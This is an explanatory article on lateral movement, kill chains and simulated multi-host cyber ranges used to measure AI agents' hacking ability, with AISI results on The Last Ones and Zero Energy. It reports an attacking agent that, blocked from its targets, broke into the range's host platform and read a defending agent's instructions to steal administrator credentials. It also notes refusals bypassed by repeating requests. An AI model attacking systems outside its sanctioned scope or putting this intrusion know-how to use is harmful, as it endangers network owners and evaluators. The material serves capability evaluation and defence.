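# Lateral movement and chained exploitation as tests of autonomous AI agents, and how realistic the tests are

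## Lateral movement, kill chains and cyber ranges

Lateral movement is the part of a computer intrusion in which an attacker who controls one machine on a network takes over others. Most serious intrusions depend on it because the first machine is seldom the one the attacker wanted. They also depend on chained exploitation, in which each break-in supplies the means for the next. Researchers now build simulated networks in which an artificial intelligence system must get into one machine, use it to reach another, and continue to a goal deep inside the network. The results serve as evidence of how far such a system could carry a real attack. The quality of that evidence is disputed because a real network may have staff watching it, and nobody has laid out a route through it in advance.

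### An ordinary intrusion

At 07:52 on 22 March 2023, an employee's computer at Capita, a British outsourcing company with about 34,500 staff, downloaded a malicious file. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, later fined Capita, and its *Penalty Notice* (2025) reconstructs what followed almost hour by hour. The cause was probably a "drive-by download", in which a device installs malicious software without its owner noticing. Investigators found no fraudulent message in the employee's email.

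This was initial access, the stage at which an attacker first gets into a network. It gave the intruder a foothold, a first machine or account under their control inside the network. The intruder now had one host (a single computer or server) out of a great many, with an ordinary employee's rights on it.

At 12:21 the same day, the intruder logged on to another machine with the credentials of a domain administrator, one of the most powerful kinds of account on a corporate network. Credentials prove a user's identity to a computer, and are usually a username and password. This move from limited rights to greater ones, called privilege escalation, had taken four and a half hours. The next day, Capita's security software detected the malware recovering saved usernames and passwords from the browsers on the first computer.

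Between 24 and 28 March the intruder explored the network and moved to more hosts. The intruder began copying data on the evening of 29 March, and by the end of the next day about 975 gigabytes had left the network, including records on 6.66 million people. Early on 31 March the intruder released ransomware, which encrypts files so that their owner cannot use them, and triggered a password reset on 59,359 accounts.

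Capita's defences raised a high-priority alert at 08:00 on the first morning, eight minutes after the download. The company aimed to respond within one hour, but it took 58 hours to quarantine the computer and change the employee's password. By then neither step could help much, because the intruder held an administrator's account and no longer needed the first machine.

### Segments and directories

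How far an intruder can get from a foothold depends largely on how the organisation has arranged its internal network. Martijn Grooten, writing for the security publication Virus Bulletin, observed that firewalls and email filters do a good job at the perimeter, but many networks look like open-plan offices inside (Grooten (2018), in *NCSC gives important advice on lateral movement*). The remedy is segmentation, which *Network security fundamentals*, from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), describes as breaking a network into smaller networks, or subnets, so that the organisation controls what passes between them. Firewalls at the boundaries apply rules about which traffic may cross, ideally letting through only what people need for their work.

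Defenders segment networks on the assumption that an attacker will eventually get in. The Australian Signals Directorate (2025), a signals intelligence and cyber security agency, notes that a network compromise usually starts with a single host. If the payroll server accepts connections only from the finance subnet, an intruder on a receptionist's computer cannot connect to it directly and must first take over a machine in finance. Pivoting means using a controlled machine to reach others that were previously out of reach, and attackers have little need for it in a network without internal boundaries. A report on the 2021 attack on Ireland's public health service, quoted in NHS Digital's *Network segmentation*, described the national health network as "primarily an unsegmented (or undivided) network". It attributed the number of organisations the attacker could reach to this and to complicated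 administrator permissions.

Permissions also matter, because a firewall that lets administrators through also lets through anyone who has stolen an administrator's password. Most large organisations keep their accounts in a central directory, usually Microsoft's Active Directory, which NCSC NZ's *Detecting and mitigating Active Directory compromises* (2024) calls the most widely used system of its kind in corporate networks. It stores a record of every user and computer. Whenever someone logs in, a server called a domain controller uses those records to determine who they are and what they may do. A domain administrator can add users, change passwords and set the rules for everybody else. Anyone who holds such an account can log in to machines and hardly needs to break into them.

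The standard precaution is tiering, which divides administrator accounts into layers. Accounts that manage office computers have no power over the domain controllers, and the most powerful accounts never log in to office computers. The second rule matters because logging in leaves traces of an account's password in the machine's memory, where an intruder may be able to collect them. Capita had no such tiers. According to the regulator's shorter statement, *Capita fined £14m for data breach affecting over 6m people* (2025), the gap had been identified as a vulnerability at least three times before the attack, and the company had not fixed it.

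### The kill chain

Security analysts have long described intrusions as a series of stages. The best-known version is in *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense*, by Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin (2011) of the American arms manufacturer Lockheed Martin. They borrowed the term "kill chain" from US military targeting doctrine, which divides an attack into finding a target, fixing its location, tracking it, targeting it, engaging it and assessing the result. The military calls this a chain because a failure at any point interrupts the whole process. They argued that an intruder also has to complete a series of stages, so a defender needs to stop only one of them.

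Their version has seven stages, and for each they list defences that could detect the attacker or get in the way.

| Stage | What the attacker does | A defence at that stage |
|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Researches and selects targets | Analysis of visits to the organisation's website |
| Weaponisation | Packages malicious software in a file or other carrier | Network intrusion detection |
| Delivery | Gets the package to the target, for instance by email | An alert user |
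| Exploitation | Triggers the malicious code, often through a software flaw | Patching the flaw |
| Installation | Plants software that keeps access open | Antivirus software |
| Command and control | Opens a channel for directing the machine from outside | Firewall rules |
| Actions on objectives | Steals or damages data, or moves on to other machines | Audit logs, decoy systems |

The model was meant to show that defenders can stop well-resourced groups that return repeatedly over years, even when those groups use "zero-day" exploits, which attack flaws that the defenders do not yet know about and for which no patch exists. The exploit is only one link in the chain, so defenders can still stop the attack at another. In an illustration by Hutchins and colleagues, defenders block an attempt in December and discover a zero-day exploit while studying it. The attackers return in March with new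 packaging and a new means of delivery, which get past the earlier defences, but they reuse the exploit, which the defenders now know about. By June the defenders have protection in place from weaponisation through to command and control. Attackers reuse tools because new ones cost money, and each reuse gives defenders another chance to stop them. Hutchins and colleagues therefore concluded that intruders have no inherent advantage.

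Lateral movement gets very little room in this scheme, appearing in the seventh and last stage as one of the things an intruder might do after the first six. That is strange given the Capita timeline. The intruder was already on a second machine with an administrator's account at 12:21 on the first day, so all but the first four and a half hours of a nine-day intrusion fall into the last stage.

### ATT&CK and the critics of the chain

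MITRE, a non-profit American research organisation, provides a finer vocabulary for those nine days in its catalogue, ATT&CK. The catalogue grew out of exercises on a live, heavily monitored section of MITRE's own corporate network. One team imitated known attackers who had already got in, another tried to spot them, and both needed common names for what the attackers did. MITRE created the first version in 2013 and released it publicly in 2015, with 96 techniques under nine tactics (Strom, Applebaum and colleagues, 2018, *MITRE ATT&CK*).

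A tactic is the reason for an action, and a technique is the way of carrying it out. For example, gaining access to credentials is a tactic, and extracting them from a computer's operating system is one technique for it. Lateral movement, privilege escalation and discovery (finding out what else is on the network) are also tactics. Strom and colleagues treat tactics as tags, so a technique that serves two purposes gets two tags.

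The kill chain uses ordered phases, but the catalogue does not put its tactics in order. MITRE's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that the tactics "may not all occur in a single intrusion" because an attacker's goals change along the way. MITRE regards the two models as complementary. Ferazza (2022), in *Cyber Kill Chain, MITRE ATT&CK, and the Diamond Model*, reaches much the same view by comparing their purposes. Lockheed Martin's analysts wanted the kill chain to make defenders more resilient, and MITRE wanted the catalogue to be a shared record of what attackers do. The catalogue draws mainly on public reports of intrusions, so it will underrepresent anything that victims have kept quiet or never detected.

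Critics of the kill chain have objections beyond its coarseness. Dark Reading's *Deconstructing The Cyber Kill Chain* complained that it encourages defenders to focus on the perimeter and on malware, while the attackers who matter thrive somewhere between the sixth and seventh stages. In Computer Weekly's *Cyber kill chain is outdated says Carbon Black*, Tom Kellermann, an executive at Carbon Black, argued that hackers now attack in cycles. Carbon Black sells security products and had an interest in declaring older thinking obsolete, but Paul Pols's *The Unified Kill Chain* gives the complaint better support. Pols, who combined the two models into a longer one, tested the assumption of a fixed sequence against case studies and found it false because attackers bypassed phases.

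This is a problem for the original argument, because a control on a stage that the attacker skips has no effect. Pols therefore advises defenders to focus less on stopping an attack as early as possible and more on the phases that occur most often or that an attack path requires. He makes pivoting a separate phase because the points where an intruder has to pivot are choke points.

Capita's experience partly supports both sides. If staff had isolated the first computer within their one-hour target, about three hours before the intruder first used the administrator account, the attack might well have ended there, as Lockheed Martin's analysts would predict. Isolating it two days later did not stop the attack. By then the intruder was doing reconnaissance again, this time from inside the network and with better credentials. The chain seems to describe fairly well how an intruder gets in, but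 it is a poor description of what happens afterwards, when the intruder has several machines to work from and losing one is not a great setback.

### Puzzles, ranges and agents

Tests of hacking skill differ in how much of this they include. The most common kind is the capture-the-flag task, or CTF, a self-contained puzzle that the player solves by retrieving a hidden string of text, the flag. One CTF might involve breaking a badly designed cipher, and another finding the flaw in a single website. What the player learns in one normally doesn't help in the next, and each task ends when the player finds the flag.

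A cyber range is a simulated network built for attack or defence exercises. *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* (2025), a collection of security tests for AI systems, describes ranges as controlled environments that imitate realistic organisational networks and complex incidents, but the term is used loosely. Of the ten ranges in that collection, one involves breaking into a blogging site and then escalating privileges, and another involves analysing recorded network traffic and dissecting a program. Both require several skills in sequence, but neither description mentions moving between hosts, and either task could appear in a capture-the-flag (CTF) exercise. The ranges relevant to lateral movement have several hosts with real boundaries between them. One example is The Last Ones, a simulated corporate network from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests the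 most advanced models. In that range, a password from one machine may be useless until the attacker reaches a different subnet, and an early mistake can block all the steps that follow.

The attacker in these tests is an AI agent, a language model that acts towards a goal and uses the result of each action to choose the next. The model itself can only read and write text, so it works inside a scaffold, software that repeatedly runs its commands, returns the results and keeps its notes. The token budget limits how much text the model may read and write in one attempt, counted in tokens (words or pieces of words). Long intrusions use many tokens, so an agent that stops halfway through a range may have met a problem it could not solve or may have run out of budget.

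## How a multi-host range forces an agent to pivot

A range forces an agent to pivot when the agent's starting machine cannot connect directly to the target machine. Designers can check this before they build anything by drawing the network as a graph. Each machine is a point, and an arrow runs from one machine to another wherever the firewalls let the first open a connection to the second. The arrows have a direction because firewalls may let an office computer open a connection to a web server but block the server from opening one to the computer.

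In addition to the arrows, the designer notes what opens each machine, such as a particular password or a flaw in its software, because connecting to a machine's login page does not get an agent past it. The agent can take over a machine if it controls another machine with an arrow to it and has what it needs to open it. Each takeover may give the agent new arrows to follow and new passwords, and the process repeats until the agent reaches its goal or runs out of machines it can open.

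### Five machines in three subnets

A hypothetical company has five machines in three subnets. The office subnet holds a reception computer and a file store, the server subnet holds an internal website and a backup server, and the data subnet holds only a customer database. Machines in the same subnet can connect to each other freely. The firewalls allow only two connections between subnets, from the file store to the website and from the backup server to the database.

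The agent starts in control of the reception computer, and its goal is the database. A document on the reception computer contains the password for the backup server, and the password for the website is saved on the file store. The file store and the database both run software with a flaw that an agent could exploit.

| Stage | Machines under the agent's control | Newly within reach | What opens the new machine |
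|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Reception computer | File store | A flaw in its software |
| After 1 takeover | Reception computer, file store | Internal website | A password saved on the file store |
| After 2 takeovers | The above and the website | Backup server | A password from the reception computer |
| After 3 takeovers | The above and the backup server | Customer database | A flaw in its software |

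The agent needs at least four takeovers, because every route from the reception computer to the database passes through the file store, the website and the backup server. These three are the kind of choke points that led Pols to make pivoting a separate phase.

The order of the steps matters as much as their number. The database is vulnerable from the start, but even an agent that knows exactly how to exploit the flaw cannot do so until it controls the backup server. The agent can find the backup server's password at the very start, but it has to remember the password until it can use it, two takeovers later.

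### One stray connection

Now suppose that a firewall rule left over from an early trial lets the reception computer connect to the database. An agent that looks around from the reception computer finds the database straight away, exploits the flaw and finishes. The shortest route has dropped from four takeovers to one, and the agent no longer needs to pivot or use either password. The range still has five machines in three subnets, but it now tests about as much as a capture-the-flag puzzle.

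The harm the stray rule does depends on what an agent needs to get into the last machine. If the database had required a password kept only on the backup server, the rule would have let the agent reach a login prompt but not log in, and the agent would still have had to go through the backup server. A careful designer therefore makes the later machines depend on the earlier ones for credentials as well as for connections.

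In most capture-the-flag environments, every machine can connect directly to every other. Ghanem (2025), in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, describes these environments as at best a handful of containers (lightweight stand-ins for separate machines) on a flat network, where a quick scan reveals all of them. AISI chose to run full virtual machines on its own physical servers rather than add firewall-like rules to containers, partly because containers would have made it hard to include Windows machines or realistic monitoring. Other groups also use the network's layout to control the order in which an agent can reach machines. The survey *Hackers or Hallucinators?* (2026) describes five lateral-movement tasks in the PACEbench benchmark, where the agent cannot connect to the internal network until it has broken into a machine on the network's edge.

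An unintended route can also run through equipment that the designer did not think to include in the network diagram. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) reports experiments that set attacking agents against defending ones. When the attacking agent could not reach its intended targets, it attacked the platform hosting the range and the defending agent's own machine. In one run, it read the defending agent's instructions on a management computer that the two agents shared. Those instructions contained administrator credentials for every machine the defender managed. Designers therefore have to include the computers that run the test in the diagram and block unintended routes through them too.

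### When the network was only a graph

Earlier researchers simulated networks as graphs instead of running real machines. Microsoft's *Gamifying machine learning for stronger security and AI models* (2021) introduced CyberBattleSim, a Python program that represents a company network as points and arrows. One machine starts out infected. The attacker sees only the parts of the network it has discovered, and at each turn it can attack a machine it already controls, attack another machine, or connect to another machine. Each flaw is an entry listing the machines it affects, the chance that an attack using it succeeds, and the result, such as a leaked password.

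Microsoft intended the simulator for reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error to earn a numerical reward. The reward was the value of each captured machine. The best possible attack on one small network takes about 20 actions. A person playing for the first time needs about 50, and an agent choosing at random took about 500 to get most of the way through the attack.

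The simulator tests route-finding but leaves out the hacking. It runs no machine code and carries no network traffic, so an agent "exploits" a flaw by selecting it and letting the program draw a random number. The agent never has to get a tool to work or search a folder of documents for the one that contains a password. Microsoft called the simulation simplistic and considered this partly a safeguard, because nobody could turn an agent trained in it directly against a real network. It also noted that storing and retrieving credentials was a challenge for such agents, which typically had no internal memory. In the five-machine network, that weakness would stop them at the backup server.

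CyberBattleSim had a crude defender that detected attacks with a fixed probability and wiped the infected machines. AISI's ranges are far more realistic in most other ways, but they had no defender in the tests AISI published up to the summer of 2026.

### Where the agent starts and which way it can go

Language-model agents can type real commands, so their ranges need real operating systems and software. The designer must then make several decisions that the graph alone does not determine.

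AISI's ranges assume that the agent already has initial access. Ghanem explained that there are many ways to get it, and that AISI was interested in what an agent could do afterwards. On the Capita timeline, such a test would begin just after the download at 07:52. Ghanem added that the ranges did not test whether an agent could use people inside the organisation to get further, so an agent could not, for example, trick a colleague of the first victim into giving up a password.

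Designers must also choose whether to build a single chain or several routes. With a single chain, every agent meets the same obstacles in the same order, which makes scores easy to compare. But an agent that cannot complete the fifth step never attempts the sixth, even if it has the skills to complete that step. *CyScenarioBench*, from the AI security testing company Irregular, instead uses attack trees, which are branching diagrams that record what each operation requires before it can begin. An agent stuck on one branch may be able to try another, but the designers then have to decide how to score progress along each branch.

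Nearly all of these ranges have a planted path, a route to the goal that the designers put there on purpose. Without one, a network might be impossible to break into, and evaluators would then learn nothing about an agent from its failure. SpecterOps, a security company that builds and sells ranges, advertises "known completion paths" with no prescribed method (SpecterOps' *Enterprise-Scale Cyber Ranges for AI Evaluations*), so the agent is free to find a different route.

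Designers surround the planted path with machines that lead nowhere so that it isn't obvious. In a typical range from *AgentCyberRange* (2026), only three to six of about 20 hosts belong to the intended chain. Ghanem thinks such red herrings matter because attacking a real corporate network is mostly open-ended exploration, and a string of successful exploits may be a dead end. He also wants clues spread across the network, such as a document on one machine that reveals the layout of another part.

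That sort of coherence is hard to automate. Programs that generate ranges usually assemble them from interchangeable parts, and in Ghanem's view, someone has to design the whole range at once to tell a believable story across several machines. The people who could do this are mostly busy defending real networks. But automation can produce many more ranges. *RangeFactory* (2026) offers 1,148 working ranges, made by placing each of 287 different attack chains in four network settings. A team of experts is unlikely to build that many by hand, and with so many chains, a lucky guess on one hardly affects the average.

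The designer also decides what to tell the agent. *RangeFactory* gives it a task description and tools but no sample exploits or guides. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) reports that in AISI's tests of The Last Ones, the agent learned whether it had finished the whole task but received no sign of partial progress. Confirming each correct step would give the agent a large hint. In the five-machine network, it would know after its first takeover that the file store lay on the planted path, which no real intruder gets to find out.

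### Credit for an unfinished attack

Agents often stop partway, and pass-or-fail scoring would give the same mark to an agent that compromised three machines and one that compromised none. Evaluators therefore place checkpoints along the chain. *RangeFactory* uses one of the simplest schemes. It scores each attempt by the deepest point the agent verifiably reached, as a fraction of the chain's length, and averages the scores over all attempts.

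The average can hide important differences between agents. In the five-machine network, an agent that always stops at the website has completed two of four takeovers and scores 50 per cent. An agent that captures the database in half of its attempts and achieves nothing in the rest also scores 50 per cent, but is plainly more worrying. The scheme would also fail to reveal the stray connection. An agent that used it to jump from the reception computer to the database would get full marks, because the database is the deepest machine in the chain. Counting completed takeovers would give that agent 25 per cent, and an evaluator ought to be suspicious when an agent reaches the goal with only a quarter of the takeovers.

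Checkpoints can also miss real progress when an agent takes a different route from the one they were designed around. *Do Agents Dream of Root Shells?* (2026) took its milestones for capture-the-flag tasks from published solutions, and warns that a solution may describe only one of several workable routes. Planted paths in ranges carry the same risk, since the designers choose the checkpoints based on their own route.

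Limits on tokens and time also affect the score. *RangeFactory* allows one attempt per range, with at most 300 turns and one hour, so an agent may fail only because it works slowly and carefully. AISI allows up to 100 million tokens for an attempt at a range, compared with 2.5 million on its narrower tasks when it wants to compare results over the years (AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*). A run of 100 million tokens cost roughly $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6 and an estimated $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese model that anyone can download, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*.

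### The Last Ones

AISI built The Last Ones to begin measuring attacks that chain together dozens of steps (AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*). The range has about 20 hosts in four subnets, and the attack has 32 steps. AISI estimates that it would take a human expert about 20 hours. SpecterOps displays a note from AISI thanking it for helping to design and build the ranges.

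The agent starts with access to the network but no credentials, as The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* describes it. Its objective is to copy sensitive data out of a protected internal database. TechInformed gives the order of the work:

- The agent surveys the network and exploits a web application.
- It steals credentials and moves laterally to other machines.
- It reverse-engineers software, which means working out what a program does without its original source code.
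- It exploits a command-and-control system.
- It compromises the automated pipeline that builds and releases the company's software.
- It copies out the data.

Lateral movement accounts for only some of the 32 steps. If the route touches all four subnets, the agent has to cross a boundary at least three times, and it can take over at most about 20 machines because the range has only about 20 hosts. A dozen or so of the steps must therefore be other work, such as searching a machine the agent already holds or taking a program apart. An agent that reaches step 16 has got that far along the chain, but it has not necessarily captured 16 machines.

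The steps also differ in difficulty. TechInformed notes that the later ones need longer sequences of actions and more specialist knowledge, so going from step 28 to step 29 may be a greater achievement than going from step 3 to step 8. McFadyen and colleagues group the 32 steps into nine milestones, but AISI's published average scores count individual steps. Knowing where an agent stalled is also not enough to tell why. AISI points out that the agent may have lacked the hacking skill for that step or been unable to keep a long plan going.

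The agent works with Kali Linux, a standard collection of security tools, and some additional tools. A long attempt produces far more text than a model can take in at once, so the scaffold uses context compaction, in which the model periodically writes a summary that replaces the earlier part of the record. This gives the agent an imperfect memory, which is still more than the players of CyberBattleSim had. If a summary left out the backup server's password in the five-machine network, the agent would have to go back to the reception computer and find it again.

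The Last Ones is a range with a single, deliberately planted attack path. UK AISI / CAISI (2026), a joint assessment by AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, notes that the range differs from a real network partly because it has this planted path, has no defenders, and does not penalize setting off alerts. Even so, no model completed it before Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026.

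### Cooling Tower

AISI's second range, Cooling Tower, simulates an attack on an industrial control system. Such systems are known as operational technology (OT), meaning computers that run physical equipment such as pumps and valves, unlike the information technology (IT) in an ordinary office. Ghanem had suggested that an OT range could imitate the hardware controllers so that evaluators could check whether the agent affected the equipment, which retrieving a hidden string would not show.

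The scenario is a single chain of seven steps, and an agent must complete the ones on ordinary IT systems before it reaches the control system. When AISI first tested Claude Mythos Preview on the range, the model got stuck in the IT sections. AISI noted that this did not necessarily mean the model was bad at attacking industrial equipment. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 later got stuck on the IT steps as well, so the two failures provide almost no evidence about either model's industrial skills. An evaluator who wanted to measure only those skills could start the agent at the control system, but would then no longer be testing whether it could get there.

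Cooling Tower also shows that step count is a poor measure of difficulty. The Decoder reported that two models had finished The Last Ones but none had finished Cooling Tower, whose chain is less than a quarter as long. AISI later announced that a newer version of Mythos Preview was the first to finish Cooling Tower.

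## What agents have completed, from The Last Ones to Zero Energy

In April 2026, AISI gave Claude Mythos Preview ten attempts at The Last Ones, each with a budget of 100 million tokens. The model completed the range in three attempts and averaged 22 of the 32 steps across all ten. The next best model, Anthropic's older Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps and never completed the range.

Mythos Preview's average of 22 steps combines three complete runs with seven that ended much earlier. The ten attempts total about 220 steps, and the three complete runs account for 96 of them. The other seven therefore averaged about 18 steps, only slightly more than Opus 4.6 did. Roughly four-fifths of the gap between the two models comes from the three complete runs.

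Comparisons with older models are based on less evidence. On the full token budget, AISI ran Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 ten times each, but Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 only five times each. It stopped OpenAI's much older GPT-4o at 10 million tokens. Models generally got further with more tokens, so GPT-4o's poor results may be partly due to the lower limit.

AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own once given access. It also warned that ranges without defences would soon be too easy to distinguish between the best models. AISI's narrower tests were already close to that point. By May, Mythos Preview was completing all six of the tasks that AISI estimated would take an expert eight hours or more, and it did so every time, even when limited to 2.5 million tokens.

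### The May results

By May, AISI had received a newer checkpoint (saved version) of Mythos Preview. This checkpoint completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. AISI took this as a sign that notable jumps in ability can happen without a new model release.

GPT-5.5's score on The Last Ones also rose, from 2 completions in 10 attempts in AISI's April figures to 3 in 10 in May. AISI attributes Mythos Preview's better scores to the newer checkpoint but doesn't explain the extra GPT-5.5 success. It may have run new attempts or counted the old ones differently. The discrepancy matters little, because a difference of one success in ten attempts could easily be chance.

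### What ten attempts can show

An agent makes different choices each time it attempts a range, so evaluators repeat the test and count the successes. If a model has a fixed chance of completing the range, its true rate, and its attempts are independent, three successes in ten make 30 per cent the best estimate of that rate. But the true rate could be quite different. At a true rate of about 7 per cent, the chance of three or more successes in ten would be about 1 in 40, as would the chance of three or fewer at a true rate of about 65 per cent. The 95 per cent confidence interval therefore runs from about 7 to 65 per cent. If evaluators calculated such an interval for every test they ran, at least 95 per cent of the intervals would contain the true rate.

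| Reported | Model | Range | Completions | 95% interval for the true rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April | Mythos Preview, first version | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| April | GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 2 of 10 | 3% to 56% |
| May | GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| May | Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 | 26% to 88% |
| May | Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |

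These intervals are too wide to rank the models. Even the apparent doubling from three successes to six between the two versions of Mythos Preview could be chance. If the two versions were equally good and had nine successes between them, the split would be at least this uneven about 37 per cent of the time. A real improvement is still more likely, because the newer version also completed Cooling Tower, which the first had failed to do.

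Ten attempts can show that a model is able to complete the range, since one success is enough. Even a model with a true success rate of 7 per cent would have about an even chance of succeeding at least once in ten fresh attempts. A real intruder doesn't usually get ten fresh attempts at the same network, though, because a failed one may alert the staff.

### Models that anyone can download

The companies behind Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 keep the models on their own systems, where they can monitor and ban users. They cannot do this with an open-weight model, because anyone can download its parameters (the numbers that determine how it behaves) and run it themselves. Users can also often undo the training that makes these models refuse harmful requests. Refusals hardly hindered AISI when it tested two open-weight models in mid-2026. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally declined one of the narrower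 tasks, and AISI got around this by repeating the request a few times.

The other model was GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released in June, which AISI found to be the most capable open-weight model at hacking at the time. On The Last Ones it got as far as Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had released a little under seven months earlier. But it reached step 7 on slightly fewer tokens than any other model and kept pace with Opus 4.6 until it stalled at step 11. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, a model seven months older that had not been among the best at hacking even when new.

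AISI estimates the lag by finding the closed model whose scores an open one matches and counting the months between their releases. On the narrower tasks, GLM-5.2 matched models released four months before it, and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched one released five months before. These results and GLM-5.2's result on the ranges gave an overall estimate of four to seven months, down from six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025. AISI treats the ranges as the weaker evidence here because it has far fewer ranges than narrow tasks. It also made no special effort to improve the open models' performance, so it may have slightly underestimated them.

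A 100-million-token attempt at a range cost an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, a little over half the price of an attempt with Opus 4.5, which got about as far. An attacker with a fixed budget could therefore afford nearly twice as many attempts with GLM-5.2.

AISI's comparison has no score for Kimi K3, another Chinese model, because its developer had not yet released the weights. AISI planned to test the model once they were released, which the developer had said would happen at the end of July.

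None of these open models came near completing The Last Ones. AISI also cautioned that the estimated lag did not show whether later open models would match the large jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April.

### A network with no planted path

By then AISI was building harder ranges. It published results from the hardest, Zero Energy, on 1 December in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). The range simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. The network is hardened, meaning its designers configured it with strong security controls, and they did not plant a route to the goal.

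AISI built the range with SpecterOps, and the NCSC helped review its security architecture, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The network has three Active Directory forests, one each for the company's corporate, management and research parts. A forest is a complete directory with its own administrators, who have no power in another forest unless the organisation grants it. An intruder who captured the most powerful account in the corporate forest, as the intruder at Capita did within hours, would not automatically control the research machines.

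The other controls address weaknesses that intruders commonly exploit. Administrators do their most sensitive work from a dedicated workstation, which keeps their passwords off ordinary office computers. The network signs or encrypts its internal traffic, so an intruder cannot easily read or alter messages between machines. Staff log in through single sign-on, and the machines run endpoint protection software, which looks for malicious activity.

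A model started on a Kali Linux machine that was connected to the network, but it had no account on that network. It had to gain control of the Windows systems in the research domain and prove it by recovering the password hash of the domain's built-in Administrator account. A hash is a scrambled form of a password that an intruder can sometimes use in place of the password. AISI told the models this goal and gave them no hints. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that AISI kept the internet switched off, so the models could not look anything up.

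Leaving out the planted path risked making the network impossible to get through. NCSC reviewers examined the design and found no complete route to the goal, according to a summary cited in Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*. No one had proved that a route existed until an attack succeeded.

### Every completed run

AISI tested three OpenAI models. GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, failed every time. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs it completed, and an unrelated infrastructure problem cut short a twelfth. AISI tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra between 10 and 13 November, and it succeeded in all 12 runs.

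| Model | Successes in completed runs | 95% interval for the true rate | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 74% to 100% | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 72% to 100% | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | | | |

GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73.1 million tokens, which would have fitted within the budget AISI allowed on The Last Ones. News reports, such as Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, focused more on its fastest run, which took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The median run took nearly three times as long and is a better guide to what a run normally takes. The costs use OpenAI's public prices and cover only the model, not the five months of work spent building the network.

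The result surprised AISI, which had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the range. Its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, told The Guardian that he had expected the range to remain unsolved for much longer. OpenAI's models solved it the first time AISI used it, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). The Romanian news site cursdeguvernare.ro reports in *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy”* that AISI had been raising its forecasts of progress all year and they were still too low.

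Twelve successes in twelve runs give a much more precise estimate of the success rate than three in ten. A model that succeeds 73.5 per cent of the time would complete all twelve runs only about once in 40 sets of twelve, since 0.735¹² is about 0.025. The true rate could still be 80 or 90 per cent, so success in every completed run doesn't mean the model always succeeds. If AISI had counted GPT-6 Astra's interrupted run as a failure, the lower end of that model's interval would have fallen only from 72 to about 62 per cent.

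The intervals account only for chance variation between runs on this network. Any weakness in Zero Energy was present in all 23 successful runs, so repeating the test doesn't average it out. AISI has a sample of one network for estimating how often the Astra models could break into hardened networks in general.

A single range also makes the improvement from one model to the next look very abrupt. On Zero Energy, OpenAI's models went from failing every attempt in July to succeeding every time in the autumn. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports a large but less dramatic change on CyScenarioBench, the company's set of complete attack scenarios, where the average success rate rose from 27 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol to 59 per cent for GPT-6 Astra. When a range has only one goal, a modest improvement can be enough to reach it every time, whereas an average over many scenarios shows more of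 the intermediate progress. Irregular's figures support AISI's finding that GPT-6 Astra was much better than its predecessor, but they also show that it failed about four times in ten on Irregular's own scenarios.

### The router and the missing defences

The most awkward flaw in the Zero Energy test was a fault in the range's router, which AISI's checks before the test had missed. AISI had meant the models to break into the network's externally reachable machines first and use them to get further in. The fault let a model disguise its connections as coming from inside the range and so reach protected internal services, even the domain controllers, directly from its starting machine.

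This is the same problem as the stray connection in the five-machine example, but in a much more elaborate network. The Astra models could skip the first pivot because they could already reach the internal servers. They had no passwords for those servers, so they still had to defeat the controls that protect accounts and machines. AISI described the starting point as "assumed compromise", meaning that the test in effect began after an intruder had got inside. AISI's earlier ranges also began at that point, but deliberately.

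GPT-5.6 Sol presumably had the same faulty router and still failed, so the fault did not make the range easy. These runs don't show whether the Astra models would have succeeded without the fault. AISI plans to tighten the isolation in the next version and to test one starting position outside the network and one inside.

Two other conditions helped the models. AISI had switched off Windows' virtualisation-based security, including Credential Guard, because it worked badly on virtual machines. Credential Guard keeps some login secrets in a protected area that an intruder cannot easily read even after taking over the computer. The effect of its absence depends on whether the models' routes relied on collecting such secrets. The software also had no patches from September 2026 or later, so by the November tests it was missing at least two months of fixes.

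The network had automated endpoint protection but no security operations centre (the team that monitors an organisation's systems for attacks), and neither people nor AI systems responded to incidents. A model could spend 15 hours on the attack, or 42, without anyone isolating a machine or resetting a password. AISI monitored the models, but only to keep them within the limits of the test.

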